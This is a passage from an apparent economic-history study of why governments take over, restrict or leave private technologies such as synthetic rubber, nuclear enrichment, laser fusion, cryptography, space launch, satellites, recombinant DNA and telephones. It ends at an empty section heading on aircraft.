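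The other improvement mixed oil into the rubber, which cut the cost of raw materials by perhaps 20%. A young Goodrich chemist named Pfau had promising laboratory results, but his managers were not interested. He moved to General Tire, which also had no research contract. General Tire would have had to disclose the process if it had used it in the government plant it operated, so it went to Canada and developed the product with Polymer Corporation in 1951.

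Canada found no private buyer for its wartime rubber complex and turned it into Polymer, a state-owned company that had to make profits to survive. Polymer hired its own staff, replaced the contractors by 1951 and paid dividends to the Canadian treasury. State ownership therefore cannot by itself explain the slow progress in the United States. Solo blames the contracts, under which companies gained almost nothing by improving the product, and the lack of anyone in government able to direct the research.

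Solo's evidence has limits. Official reports credited the government program with both improvements, and the RFC paid for later development and testing of cold rubber. There was also no private American Buna S industry to compare the program with. Phillips wanted to own rubber plants, so the expected sale may have supplied some of the incentive that Solo attributes to its being outside the program.

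### Why other expensive projects stayed private

Investors' reluctance did not always lead to state ownership. Military orders were enough to get Engineering Research Associates, which built computers for the Navy, and Boeing's jet airliner started under private ownership. Both firms expected to have a buyer, which Standard had asked for in 1939 but did not get.

A guaranteed purchase would have been harder to arrange for rubber. Most buyers would be tire makers and motorists, and a company building plants in 1942 needed some protection against the return of cheap natural rubber after the war. The government could have promised to buy rubber for years afterward, but owning the plants let it build them without a long negotiation over price. This explanation fits what happened, although federal officials may simply have extended an arrangement they had settled on in May 1941.

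The presence of large firms does not explain the difference. The government owned the rubber program's plants even though Standard, Du Pont and the four biggest tire makers took part. Engineering Research Associates was a new company with few assets. Large firms mattered more as operators and eventual buyers, because few others could run such plants or afford them.

Expected peacetime demand is the best guide to how long state ownership lasts. Penicillin makers expected a large civilian market and owned many of their plants from the start. Styrene had buyers in 1946, and most of the Buna S plants had them by 1955. Demand for the product is not enough, however, because the particular plant must also be able to cover its costs without the state. Farmers wanted fertilizer throughout the 1920s, but nobody showed that Muscle Shoals could make it cheaply enough to earn a profit.

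The uranium plants would not have attracted private money in 1946, since they had no civilian customers. But that explains only why the government had to build them, not why Congress barred private companies from building their own.

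## Does the need for secrecy lead to takeover?

The need for secrecy could explain both why the government had to build uranium plants and why Congress barred private companies from building them. But atomic energy is the only one of the sixteen cases in which secrecy clearly contributed to a full takeover. In the other cases, officials usually let private owners keep their property but restricted what they could disclose, as the Navy did with the makers of its fire-control machines.

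The argument for state ownership applies to technologies that are valuable because rivals lack them. Private companies tend to spread what they know. They sell products that a rival can buy and take apart, their scientists publish results, and their engineers leave for other firms. Even patents require inventors to publish their inventions. To stop these leaks, a government needs control over the materials, the people who know how to use them, and the written information, and ownership provides all three at once.

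But a state can also protect secrets without owning the firm, by licensing materials, vetting employees and classifying documents. The need for secrecy justifies a takeover only if such measures would fail, or if the state wants nobody else to have the technology.

### The atomic monopoly

The Manhattan Project, the Army's wartime program to build the atomic bomb, cost about $2 billion and relied heavily on private organizations. Du Pont built and ran the reactors that made plutonium, Union Carbide ran a uranium plant in Tennessee, and the University of California ran the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Physicists had already agreed among themselves to withhold papers on nuclear fission. *Security Classification of Information*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website, explains that the project then applied government secrecy rules to many company and university employees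 for the first time.

Barely twenty officials had formal access to information from every part of the Manhattan Project, according to a history by Richard Hewlett, the Energy Department's chief historian, in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). Private contractors were able to work under strict secrecy, and most Americans knew nothing of the bomb until Hiroshima. The Soviet Union learned a good deal about it from spies at Los Alamos, even though the government owned the laboratory.

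Congress considered a monopoly on nuclear materials before it settled on strict secrecy. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have banned private ownership of fissionable material and the facilities that used it, but it favored free publication of basic science. Many leading physicists wanted that freedom, and Enrico Fermi warned that the country would lose its scientific lead without it. Early in 1946, news of Soviet spying in the United States and Canada pushed McMahon's committee toward secrecy, and the committee changed the title of one section from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information." Some members of the House wanted to go further and return the whole atomic project to the military for five years. A motion to send the bill back to committee failed by only nine votes.

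This sequence suggests that Congress did not take over atomic energy mainly to protect scientific information, since the monopoly was already in a draft that would have released much of that information. Both the monopoly and the secrecy rules were meant to keep the bomb from other countries. Government ownership of uranium and plutonium prevented anyone else from using them, while the secrecy rules prevented people from sharing what they knew.

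### Secret from birth

The 1946 act created a category called Restricted Data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to produce power, except data the Atomic Energy Commission decided to release. A document normally becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists until an official releases it. Lawyers call this the born-secret or born-classified doctrine.

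The Commission applied the doctrine to private citizens as well as government employees. On this view, a physicist working at home with no government data could create a state secret. Attorney General Tom Clark told the Commission in 1947 that Congress had probably intended this, but admitted the law was unclear and suggested an amendment. The Commission passed his letter to Congress, which did nothing. The question mattered little at first because the government controlled almost all nuclear research through its contracts.

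Declassification was slow. In August 1948 the Commission opened most research in physics and biology, but not work on fission, weapons or the heaviest elements, so researchers could not do unclassified work on uranium, plutonium or reactors.

### What the government released

By 1953 companies were pressing for access to reactor technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government monopoly on reactors that began in 1946. It allowed companies to own reactors under license and to see some Restricted Data if they followed the Commission's security rules. A 1964 law let them own fissionable material, also under license.

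| Part of the field | Under the 1946 act | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Power reactors | State monopoly | Private ownership under license from 1954 |
| Fissionable material | State ownership | Private ownership under license from 1964 |
| Uranium enrichment | State plants | Commission sought private owners for new plants from about 1971 |
| Nuclear weapons | State monopoly | Never released |
| Weapon designs | Secret from birth | Some general principles released, but no private ownership |

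The release of reactors still depended on public money. Tybout's *The Public Investment in Atomic Power Development*, an economist's study from the mid-1950s, puts the Commission's spending on reactor development between 1947 and mid-1955 at $793 million, nearly half of it for military and classified projects. Companies spent $4.9 million on a program that let them study classified reactor data.

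The best evidence that secrecy matters is which technologies the government released and which it kept. Reactors and bombs came from the same wartime project, so neither their origin nor their wartime emergence can explain why the government treated them differently. Hewlett's explanation is that reactor secrets lost their value quickly as the technology improved, and that losing them would not have seriously threatened national security. A bomb design or a cheap way to enrich uranium, by contrast, could help another country become a nuclear power.

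Cost also helped keep uranium enrichment under government control. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form that most easily sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7% in natural uranium to a few percent in reactor fuel and far more in bombs. In *Supplying enriched uranium* (1973), Abajian and Fishman noted that enrichment was the only step in making nuclear fuel still entirely in government hands. They attributed this to secrecy and to expense, as the three existing plants had cost about $2 billion. Both worked for Electro-Nucleonics, a company that hoped to enter the business.

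Secrecy also made private investment harder. The Commission had invited companies to own new plants, but it kept the detailed costs classified, so companies could not easily judge whether a plant would be profitable. The government did not sell the company that ran its enrichment plants until 1998.

### Private work on centrifuges

The government's plants used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. Lighter molecules pass through slightly more often, so each stage enriches the gas very little. A gas centrifuge spins the gas instead and pushes the heavier molecules toward the wall. If each stage multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by α, raising the concentration from *x₀* to *x₁* takes at least

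*N = ln[(x₁ / (1 − x₁)) / (x₀ / (1 − x₀))] / ln α*

stages in series. Abajian and Fishman give α as at most 1.00429 for diffusion and 1.1 to 1.2 for the centrifuges that the Austrian scientist Gernot Zippe described in 1960. Going from 0.7% to 3.2%, a typical level for reactor fuel, therefore takes at least 361 diffusion stages but only 9 to 17 centrifuge stages. A centrifuge handles little gas, so a plant needs many of them side by side. But it uses only 10% to 15% as much electricity as a diffusion plant and can be much smaller.

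American companies became interested in centrifuges around 1960. General Electric estimated that a $6 million research program could make them competitive, according to a declassified Commission paper published by the National Security Archive. The Commission worried about countries secretly building small plants, but it could not easily refuse the companies. Private firms in Western Europe had done much of the recent work, and refusal would have left the market to them.

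The Commission first responded with a rule, effective April 1961, that let companies see its centrifuge data if they followed its security rules, shared their results and licensed their inventions to the government. The rule applied even to companies that did not want the data.

By 1964 the Commission's own contractors were well ahead of private industry, so its staff proposed cutting off private access to the government's data. A second rule, Part 26, would have required anyone with privately developed nuclear secrets to get a permit before sharing them. The staff also considered banning private people from sharing or receiving centrifuge data altogether, but rejected the idea because it would raise the question of whether the government was taking property without compensation.

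Part 26 never took effect. In 1965 a Justice Department lawyer doubted that Congress had given the Commission such sweeping power. In 1966 the department accepted a milder version without criminal penalties, but public comments in 1967 brought new objections. The New York City Bar Association argued that the law gave only "fragile support" for such limits and that they would violate the right to free speech. The staff tried narrower definitions, but these seemed to leave too many loopholes. In January 1969 the commissioners sent the legal questions to outside experts, and the five-year effort ended.

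The Commission nevertheless kept private industry out of enrichment until around 1971, a policy Abajian and Fishman call a prohibition. It then invited companies to build the next plants and gave seven companies, including General Electric, Exxon Nuclear and Abajian and Fishman's employer, access to classified enrichment technology. Until then, the government had restricted the companies without taking them over, and had relied on its own contractors to develop a better machine.

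### KMS Fusion

In laser fusion, lasers compress a pellet of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse and release energy. The physics overlaps with that of a hydrogen bomb, and the Livermore weapons laboratory had a classified program by 1963. Keith Brueckner, a physicist who had worked at Los Alamos, became interested after attending a Soviet-organized conference in 1968. The Commission turned down his ideas, according to Scienceline (2015), a science magazine. He got money from the Defense Department for theoretical studies and then turned to Keeve Siegel, a physics professor who ran KMS Industries.

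KMS consulted the Commission on its own initiative in late 1969. In an interview for the American Institute of Physics, Brueckner recalled telling the Commission's director of classification about the work. The Commission had no Part 26 to apply, so it returned to a method from the 1950s, the no-cost contract, in which the government pays nothing but the company agrees to follow the government's secrecy rules. With this contract, the Commission also did not have to prove that it could control private research by regulation.

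According to GAO, KMS Fusion, the subsidiary that did the work, was formed in 1971 and produced the first neutrons from laser fusion in the United States on May 1, 1974. The parent company announced the result on May 13. Physics Today's *KMS claims thermonuclear neutrons from laser implosion* (1974) reported more cautiously that the group had seen what it believed to be such neutrons. Private investors had paid for everything until then, but the company soon asked the Commission for money.

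KMS's scientific results disappointed its investors. The company had promised electricity for the grid within ten years, but its results fell far short of its computer simulations (Mehlhorn, 2024, *From KMS Fusion to HB11 Energy*). It later collapsed. Secrecy probably added to its difficulties, but its excessive promises and the cost of the research are enough to explain why it needed public support.

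KMS worked on technology closely related to the hydrogen bomb and had private money, yet the government did not take it over. Officials already had a laser fusion program at Livermore, so they did not need the company's laboratory. They needed only to keep its results from other countries, and a contract could do that as long as the company cooperated.

### Secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government restrict private inventions without a contract. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to the defense agencies. If the head of an agency believes that publication would be "detrimental to the national security," the office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The inventor still owns the invention but may not disclose it, and can ask the agency for compensation.

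Brueckner applied for a patent on fusion fuel pellets in July 1970, and that October the Patent Office imposed a secrecy order that lasted four years. The office then refused the patent because federal law bars patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. A court ruled in Brueckner's favor in June 1980 because the pellets had other uses.

The House Committee on Government Operations found about 3,500 secrecy orders in force in 1980. Most covered inventions by the government or its contractors. Of the 1,117 orders that the Energy Department renewed in one year, 924 covered inventions from the department or its predecessors, 117 were renewed at the request of foreign governments, and only 76 covered privately owned applications.

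For the inventors affected, the difference between restriction and confiscation could be small. Since 1945 they had filed 29 compensation claims with the Defense Department, roughly one for every thousand secrecy orders the department's patent board had requested. The department rejected ten of them. Defense agencies argued that an invention intended only for the government had no market value if the government chose not to use it, so its inventor had lost nothing. No court had reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified.

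Secrecy orders are therefore a cheap substitute for ownership, but *AI Policy Levers* (Fischer, Leung and colleagues, 2021) points out that they apply only to patent applications. Inventors can avoid them by not applying for a patent, though those working on nuclear technology must still report relevant inventions to the Energy Department. The orders also do little in fields where researchers publish results online before anyone has time to review them.

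### Guarding materials and guarding ideas

Secrecy rules are most effective when the technology also depends on something physical that is scarce and hard to hide. Gaseous diffusion fit this description well. The largest American plant, in Paducah, Kentucky, had 30 buildings on 74 acres, and the country's three plants together could use as much electricity as Minnesota. Even a country that knew how to build such a plant could hardly hide it.

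Centrifuges weakened this protection. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation Risk* (2012) describes a Union Carbide report that concluded a country could build a small secret plant without too much difficulty. The United States also tried to control the machines abroad, stopping a company in occupied Germany from selling centrifuges to Brazil in 1954 and pressing its European allies to classify the technology in 1960 (National Security Archive, 2015). These efforts may have delayed the spread of centrifuges, but in the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, an engineer who had worked for a Dutch contractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment program.

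Ideas without a physical bottleneck are even harder to guard. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the reporter Howard Morland had written using public sources and interviews. The government persuaded a federal judge to block the article, partly by arguing that it combined facts that nobody had published together. That September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter on the same subject by another private citizen, Charles Hansen, and the government dropped its case. A year later the Justice Department decided not to prosecute anyone.

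Readers of the published idea still could not build a hydrogen bomb, because they lacked the plutonium or enriched uranium. The government could tolerate losing control of the idea because it and other governments still guarded the materials. The government also let private companies own reactor fuel under license, which suggests that inspection and licensing can protect a bottleneck material without state ownership if the material is not immediately usable in a weapon.

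The government still applies the born-secret doctrine to enrichment methods. In 2001 the Energy Department ruled that SILEX, a privately developed laser method of enriching uranium, contained Restricted Data, according to FAS. It classified the information without taking ownership of the process. But the department later declassified some old centrifuge data, partly because an outside researcher had studied the subject independently.

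Taking over a firm, like imposing secrecy rules, keeps an idea secret only while few people elsewhere can work it out. If the government had bought KMS Fusion, it could have controlled the company's staff and documents, but not the foreign scientists working on laser fusion. The same problem applies to encryption methods, which need no scarce material.

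## Does a large civilian market keep a technology private?

A large civilian market seems to help private owners keep a technology, but in some cases most of the market appeared only after the government had decided to release the technology. Encryption is the best test, because businesses and intelligence agencies wanted opposite things from it. In space launch, communications satellites and recombinant DNA, it is easier to mistake whether the market or the government's decision came first.

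### How customers could protect private owners

Customers can pay for a technology's development. If expected sales cover the cost, the state has no shortfall to make up, whereas it did with the wartime rubber plants.

A company with civilian customers also has sales to protect, so it will lobby, sue and look for allies in Congress to fight a takeover. When the state is the only customer, hardly anyone outside the government has a reason to fight one.

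Secrecy costs more when a technology has a civilian market. A government that is the only user of a code loses little by hiding it. Once banks and software companies use similar codes, rules that keep good encryption from foreign armies also keep it from foreign customers. Atomic energy had no such customers in 1946.

### Cryptography before businesses wanted it

For about 25 years after World War II, the NSA and its predecessors had a near-monopoly on American cryptography without seizing a single company. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) describes the market of that period as almost entirely military. American firms built most of the government's equipment, but under exclusive contracts. For the few companies that sold encryption machines openly, the best customers were other governments. *Cryptography* (Diffie, 2007) adds that encryption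 cost too much for widespread business use before modern electronics. Low demand may therefore explain the monopoly as well as secrecy does.

Demand for encryption grew in the 1970s as computers began to exchange data. In 1977 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, adopted an algorithm from IBM as the federal Data Encryption Standard (DES). Agencies had to use it for sensitive but unclassified information, and private companies could too. According to Leung, the NSA had insisted that IBM cut the key, the secret number that locks and unlocks a message, to less than half its original length.

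An eavesdropper without the key can try every possible one. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so cutting it from *n* bits to *m* divides the work by

*2^(n − m)*

Businesses got a public encryption standard, DES, in 1977, but it was weaker than IBM's original design, which suited the NSA. Its 56-bit key had about 72 quadrillion possible values. A 40-bit key, the length that American companies could later export easily, takes only 1/65,536 as much work to break.

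Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University had meanwhile solved a problem that kept encryption out of mass use. Before two people could exchange encrypted messages, someone had to deliver a secret key to them safely. A group of 1,000 people needed 499,500 keys for every pair to have its own. In public-key cryptography, which van Oorschot's *Public Key Cryptography's Impact on Society* dates to 1975 and 1976, each person has one key to publish and one to keep private, so the same group needs only 1,000 pairs of keys. Strangers could now exchange secrets over an open network. Three researchers at MIT soon produced RSA, the first practical version.

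### The fight over publication

The NSA first tried to control the research. In 1977 it told Fred Weingarten, a National Science Foundation official, that federal law gave the agency exclusive authority over work on cryptography. When Weingarten challenged the claim, the agency backed down and settled for reviewing grant proposals. That July, an NSA employee warned an engineering society that an upcoming conference could break export law. The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) describes this warning as unofficial. Hellman's university consulted its lawyers, and the presentation went ahead.

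In 1978 the NSA obtained secrecy orders on two private patent applications, then withdrew both orders after protests. The next year its director, Bobby Inman, called for cryptography to be secret from the moment it is created, like atomic weapons data. He also asked the American Council on Education, an association of universities, to study limits on publication. The council's panel rejected legal restraints and proposed that researchers voluntarily submit papers for review. Many did, and Leung cites a report that the NSA suggested changes to fewer than 10% of the papers.

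Cryptography research stayed open this time, but commerce had little to do with it. Few companies sold encryption in the late 1970s, and the resistance came from professors, university lawyers and scientific societies defending free inquiry. Congress had also never passed a law for cryptography like the Atomic Energy Act, and Diffie and Landau say the government made no serious effort to get one.

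### The NSA's bid to be the only supplier

The US government came closest to taking over civilian cryptography in the mid-1980s, when the NSA proposed to become the country's sole provider of encryption equipment and keys. The agency also wanted to replace DES with its own secret algorithms, sealed inside tamper-resistant chips that only approved organizations could buy.

By the time the NSA announced that it would not support renewing DES, banks had spent heavily on equipment that used it, and the American Bankers' Association complained publicly. The National Bureau of Standards renewed the standard in 1988 over the NSA's objections. Congress also put the Bureau, a civilian agency, in charge of computer security standards for civilian use, against the Reagan administration's wishes.

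This episode is better evidence that customers can protect private ownership, because users defended a product they had already paid for. But some companies joined an NSA program in which the agency vetted their designs and helped bring them to market, because its approval made the products easier to sell to the government.

### Export controls as a lever

After failing to control research, the government relied on export controls. The State Department treated encryption as a munition, so a company usually needed an export license that named the product and the customer. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, and maintaining separate domestic and foreign versions was expensive, so many companies sold the weaker, exportable version everywhere.

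Netscape limited the free download of its browser to encryption weak enough to export, while the boxed version sold in American shops had keys of up to 128 bits. Most Americans took the free download. The National Research Council concluded that export controls had weakened encryption in many products available in the United States, where the law did not restrict it. The large foreign market thus gave the government power over domestic products that it probably could not have obtained from Congress.

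The same pattern held in June 2026, when the Commerce Department required the AI developer Anthropic to get a license before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Anthropic's many paying customers made the order costly but did not prevent it.

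Officials loosened controls on encryption first where commercial demand was strongest. By 1996 companies could export encryption of any strength for banking and money transactions. Under a 1992 agreement, the government also sped up approval for mass-market software with 40-bit keys. A personal computer could break such a key in about a month, but even weak encryption would make the NSA's work much harder if many messages used it, because the agency's equipment had to decide within a fraction of a second whether to record a message.

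### The Clipper chip

In 1993 the Clinton administration tried to give businesses strong encryption while keeping the government's access to messages. Its Clipper chip, for telephones and similar devices, used an 80-bit key, which takes about 16.8 million times as much work to break as a DES key. Federal agencies would hold a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts, and police with legal authority could obtain both. The scheme was voluntary, but the administration offered easier exports to companies that adopted it.

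Of 320 public comments on the proposal, 318 opposed it. Companies doubted that foreigners would buy a product with built-in access for American police. The Justice Department agreed to buy 9,000 devices from AT&T to start the market, but all other buyers together bought fewer than 8,000. The proposal failed mainly because customers did not buy the devices, though a flaw that AT&T's own researchers found in the design probably contributed.

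Under a second plan, in 1996, private companies would hold the keys. The government would let firms export DES products for two years if they promised to build the new system. Most companies were no more interested in this plan than in the first, and the government relaxed the rules on 56-bit exports in September 1998, before the two years were over. The change came too late to satisfy buyers, because a civil liberties group had broken DES earlier that year with a machine that cost less than $250,000.

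### Why the government gave way

By September 1999, a House bill to free encryption exports had passed all five committees that reviewed it. Vice President Gore then announced that the administration would make similar changes itself, which let it control the details. From January 2000, key length no longer determined whether most products could be exported. Retail products needed a single government review, normally completed within 30 days. Licenses were still required for many sales to foreign governments and for equipment that protected large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

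Diffie and Landau give the Internet the largest role in the loosening of export controls on encryption, because it created a demand for encryption that officials could not ignore. Diffie had helped invent the technology, and both worked for a computer company that wanted to export it, so they had a stake in the dispute. But they also describe causes outside the civilian market. Officials had begun to justify the controls as a tool against criminals, and as proposals shifted toward the needs of the police, the intelligence agencies lost interest. The armed forces wanted to buy ordinary commercial software with good security, which companies had little reason to make under the old rules. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support.

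Software is also hard to contain whether or not anyone sells it. Philip Zimmermann released his encryption program, Pretty Good Privacy, for free in 1991, and it soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's code as a book, and the government did not object. This supports Vermeer's view that governments struggle to control things without a physical form. But the National Research Council pointed out that export controls could still reach products from large vendors, which most businesses preferred because free programs were less convenient and had no established company behind them.

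Nobody knew how large the affected market was. The council's estimates ranged from several hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, depending on whether one counted only security products or every product that might include encryption. One trade group reported $160 million in known losses for 1993, while another estimated that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk, so lobbyists were mainly defending expected sales.

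The 2000 change to the encryption rules survived the attacks of September 11, 2001. Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls after the attacks, but neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress supported him, and he gave up within weeks. The Navy had taken control of radio when the country went to war in 1917, but by 2001 encryption was part of ordinary commerce. That may be why the attacks did not lead to new controls, although Diffie and Landau think officials had already taken terrorism into account when they changed the rules.

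### Space launch

American companies built the early space rockets, many of which began as missiles, but sold them to the government. NASA and the Air Force ran the launches, and the few companies that wanted satellites in orbit paid NASA to launch them. In the early 1980s the government planned to move nearly all launches to its own Space Shuttle at prices below the full cost of a flight, which private rockets could hardly compete with.

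A small Texas company, Space Services, sent the first privately funded rocket into space in September 1982, using a motor from a surplus missile. It had to get permission from many federal agencies, none of which had clear responsibility for private launches. The Commercial Space Launch Act of 1984 made the Department of Transportation responsible for licensing them.

The law did not immediately create a commercial launch industry, because the Shuttle was still taking the customers. After the *Challenger* disaster in January 1986, President Reagan announced that NASA would stop launching commercial satellites. The makers of the older rockets then began selling launches themselves, and the Air Force helped by ordering more rockets for its own satellites. The first licensed launch took place in March 1989, more than four years after the law.

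The American civilian market for private launches therefore came after the government decided to allow them. The government's own cheap service had held it back. Some demand already existed, since the European company Arianespace was winning commercial customers, and this gave officials a reason to act. But the state remained the most important buyer in the United States long afterward, according to Leung's account of the aerospace industry. SpaceX reached orbit with a privately developed rocket in September 2008, and that December NASA gave it a $1.6 billion contract for twelve cargo flights to the International Space Station.

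### Telstar and Comsat

Communications satellites had a private developer and waiting customers from the start. AT&T paid for Telstar, which its Bell Labs designed and built, and reimbursed NASA for the launch on July 10, 1962. Within two weeks, the satellite relayed live television across the Atlantic. AT&T already sold overseas calls by cable and radio, so it had good reason to expect a satellite system would pay for itself.

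Seven weeks after the launch, President Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act, which gave the American share of international satellite service to a new company, the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat. Communications companies could own up to half its shares, and the public would buy the rest. The president appointed three of its fifteen directors. AT&T became a large shareholder and a customer, but it could not run the international system it had planned.

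AT&T's market strength worked against it, because many legislators feared that the company would extend its telephone monopoly into space. Some also objected that taxpayers had paid for the rockets that satellites depended on. A group of senators led by Estes Kefauver wanted full public ownership and filibustered the bill for days, until the Senate voted to cut off debate for the first time since 1927. The administration also wanted satellites to serve poorer countries and to show American leadership during the Cold War, aims that a private telephone company might not have shared.

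Comsat was a partial takeover. Private investors paid for it, but Congress decided who could own it and what it would do. Expected revenue probably helps explain why Congress did not need to spend public money on a state-owned system, but that revenue did not protect the firm that had done the work. A market may protect private ownership in general without protecting a dominant company. Congress's rules also covered only international service. In 1972 regulators opened domestic satellite service to competing companies, and Western Union launched the first American domestic communications satellite two years later.

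### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, inserted genes from one organism into bacteria, which copied the genes as they multiplied. Federal grants supported the work. Some scientists worried that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease, and in 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to pause certain experiments. About 140 scientists and others met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk, such as using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory.

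The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, turned these ideas into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines bound only institutions that received its money. Companies were free to ignore them, though most said they would comply. Congress considered several bills in 1977 and 1978 that would have extended the rules to industry, and universities and scientists lobbied against them. None passed, and even these bills would have regulated private research without transferring it to the state.

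Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech two months before the guidelines appeared. Nobody was yet selling a product made with recombinant DNA, but the company could see a market among people with diabetes, who were already buying insulin from pigs and cattle. Scientists at Genentech and a California hospital used bacteria to make human insulin in 1978, and the drug company Eli Lilly began selling it in 1982. Genentech's shares more than doubled within an hour of their first sale to the public in October 1980, two years before the insulin went on sale.

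This development was funded in the expectation of customers, as Telstar was. Whether that market could have prevented a takeover went untested, because no agency wanted one. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969 and ratified an international ban by 1975. Secrecy would also have made little sense, because university laboratories had already published and copied the method.

### Which came first?

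| Technology | Decision | Civilian market before | Civilian market after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Freer exports, 2000 | At least several hundred million dollars a year | 865 products from 55 countries in a 2016 survey that Leung cites |
| Space launch | Private launches under license, 1984 | Paying customers, but all American launches went through the government | More than 130 launches by SpaceX alone in 2024 |
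| International satellites | Comsat, 1962 | No satellite service, but customers for overseas calls (the 1956 Atlantic cable carried 36 at once) | 240 telephone circuits on Comsat's first satellite, in 1965 |
| Recombinant DNA | Guidelines that did not bind companies, 1976 | No products, but an established market for animal insulin | Human insulin on sale from 1982 |

Cryptography is the only one of the four in which a substantial private industry existed before the main decision and helped bring it about. Even there, the government had created part of the demand with DES, and its export rules then held back sales. Those rules were not the only cause of the market's slow growth, since encryption was also uncommon inside the United States, where people could use any strength they liked. The National Research Council partly blamed a general lack of concern about security.

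The later market for space launch is weak evidence of why the government chose release in 1984. Most of SpaceX's 2024 launches were to build its own Internet service, Starlink, which nobody could have counted as demand at the time. The fairer measure of demand in 1984 is the handful of satellite operators who were paying NASA or Arianespace for launches.

Whether recombinant DNA had a large civilian market depends on the date. In 1976 companies could sell only the prospect of future products. By 1982, when large-scale production began, human insulin was entering a market that animal insulin had built over sixty years. The 1982 market is the relevant one here because nobody had proposed a takeover between those dates.

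## Why do countries treat the same technology differently?

Countries often treat the same technology differently because they already have different laws, state enterprises and governing parties when it arrives. Governments made different choices about who should own nuclear power, telephones and aircraft, so a technology's features alone do not decide its ownership. Britain and France took over their electricity companies in the late 1940s even though nearly every household and business bought electricity.

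### Nuclear power

France and Britain put civil nuclear power under state ownership, while private utilities ran most reactors in the United States, West Germany and Japan. Mulder's IMF article *The New Wave of Nationalization* (2026) lists electricity among the industries that the French and British governments took over after World War II. State companies already ran the power stations when reactors were ready to supply the grid, so neither government had to take over private reactors.

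Most American utilities were private, but the government came close to building a set of large reactors itself. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes how the parties fought over the 1954 law that let companies own reactors. Republicans wanted private ownership, while Democrats feared giving away technology that taxpayers had paid for and suspected the Eisenhower administration of trying to weaken the TVA, the federal power agency. The law passed only after six months of debate and one of the longest filibusters in the Senate's history.

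In 1956 the Democrats tried again with the Gore-Holifield bill, which would have ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to build six large nuclear plants in different parts of the country. It passed the Senate easily but lost in the House by twelve votes. The Commission's chairman, Lewis Strauss, fought the bill because he suspected its sponsors of wanting an "atomic TVA." Private owners still needed public help, so in 1957 Congress agreed to cover up to $500 million of damage from a reactor accident, on top of private insurance, and limited what victims could claim beyond that.

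Nuclear weapons do not explain the difference between countries, since the United States, Britain and France all built them. The Cold War does not explain it either, because American politicians used it to justify a state monopoly, private reactors and public reactors. According to a history by the NRC, the federal agency that regulates reactors, Cold War concerns led Congress to prevent commercial use of nuclear energy in 1946 and led officials to reverse course by 1954. In 1956, Senator Albert Gore called for government plants, arguing that losing the nuclear power race to the Soviet Union would be "catastrophic."

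In Japan, private power companies had enough influence to keep the government from owning the industry. Tolliday (2012), in *Crumbling Dream*, explains that they supported nuclear power but did not want to pay for developing it or let the government own the plants. They imported proven American reactors with help from the Ministry of International Trade and Industry. The ministry also wanted a breeder reactor, which makes its own fuel, because Japan has few energy resources. The companies never accepted that energy independence should matter more than cost, and they paid only 15% of the bill for Monju, a breeder that opened in 1995 and closed within months after a leak in its cooling system. The state paid most of the cost because private companies would not, as the American government had done with synthetic rubber, but it left the commercial reactors to the companies.

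### Telephones

European states owned telephones mainly because they were already involved in the telegraph. Wallsten (2005) reached this conclusion in *Returning to Victorian Competition, Ownership, and Regulation* by comparing European countries in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

British law tied the telephone to the telegraph. The Post Office bought the country's telegraph companies in 1870. Ten years later a court ruled that a telephone counted as a telegraph under the existing law, so private telephone companies needed a Post Office license. The Post Office bought the last large one in 1912, according to Broadband Breakfast, and the telephones stayed state-owned until 1984.

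The American Post Office had a telegraph even earlier. Congress paid $30,000 for a line between Washington and Baltimore, which the Post Office took over in 1845. The postmaster general, Cave Johnson, wanted to keep the line, but Congress would not pay to extend it, and in 1847 the Post Office leased it to a private operator. By 1866 Western Union had bought its last national competitors. Supporters of a government telegraph kept proposing bills, but all of them died in committee. *One System, Universal Service?* (2018), an essay on the industry's history, concludes that fear of monopoly never outweighed fear of government overreach. Telephone companies therefore developed beside a private telegraph, and federal control during World War I lasted only a year.

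A state could also reverse its policy. Balbi describes a failed nationalization of the Italian telephone between 1903 and 1907, after which private operators returned. Several Scandinavian countries allowed vigorous private competition.

Many states kept their telephone monopolies, but probably not because they provided better service. Wallsten found that where companies competed and faced no threat of expropriation, there were more telephones and lower prices, even in rural areas. In a related working paper, Wallsten also found that state monopolies had fewer telephones and higher long-distance prices than private monopolies, after allowing for differences in income. These are correlations, and poor service may have had other causes.

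### Aircraft

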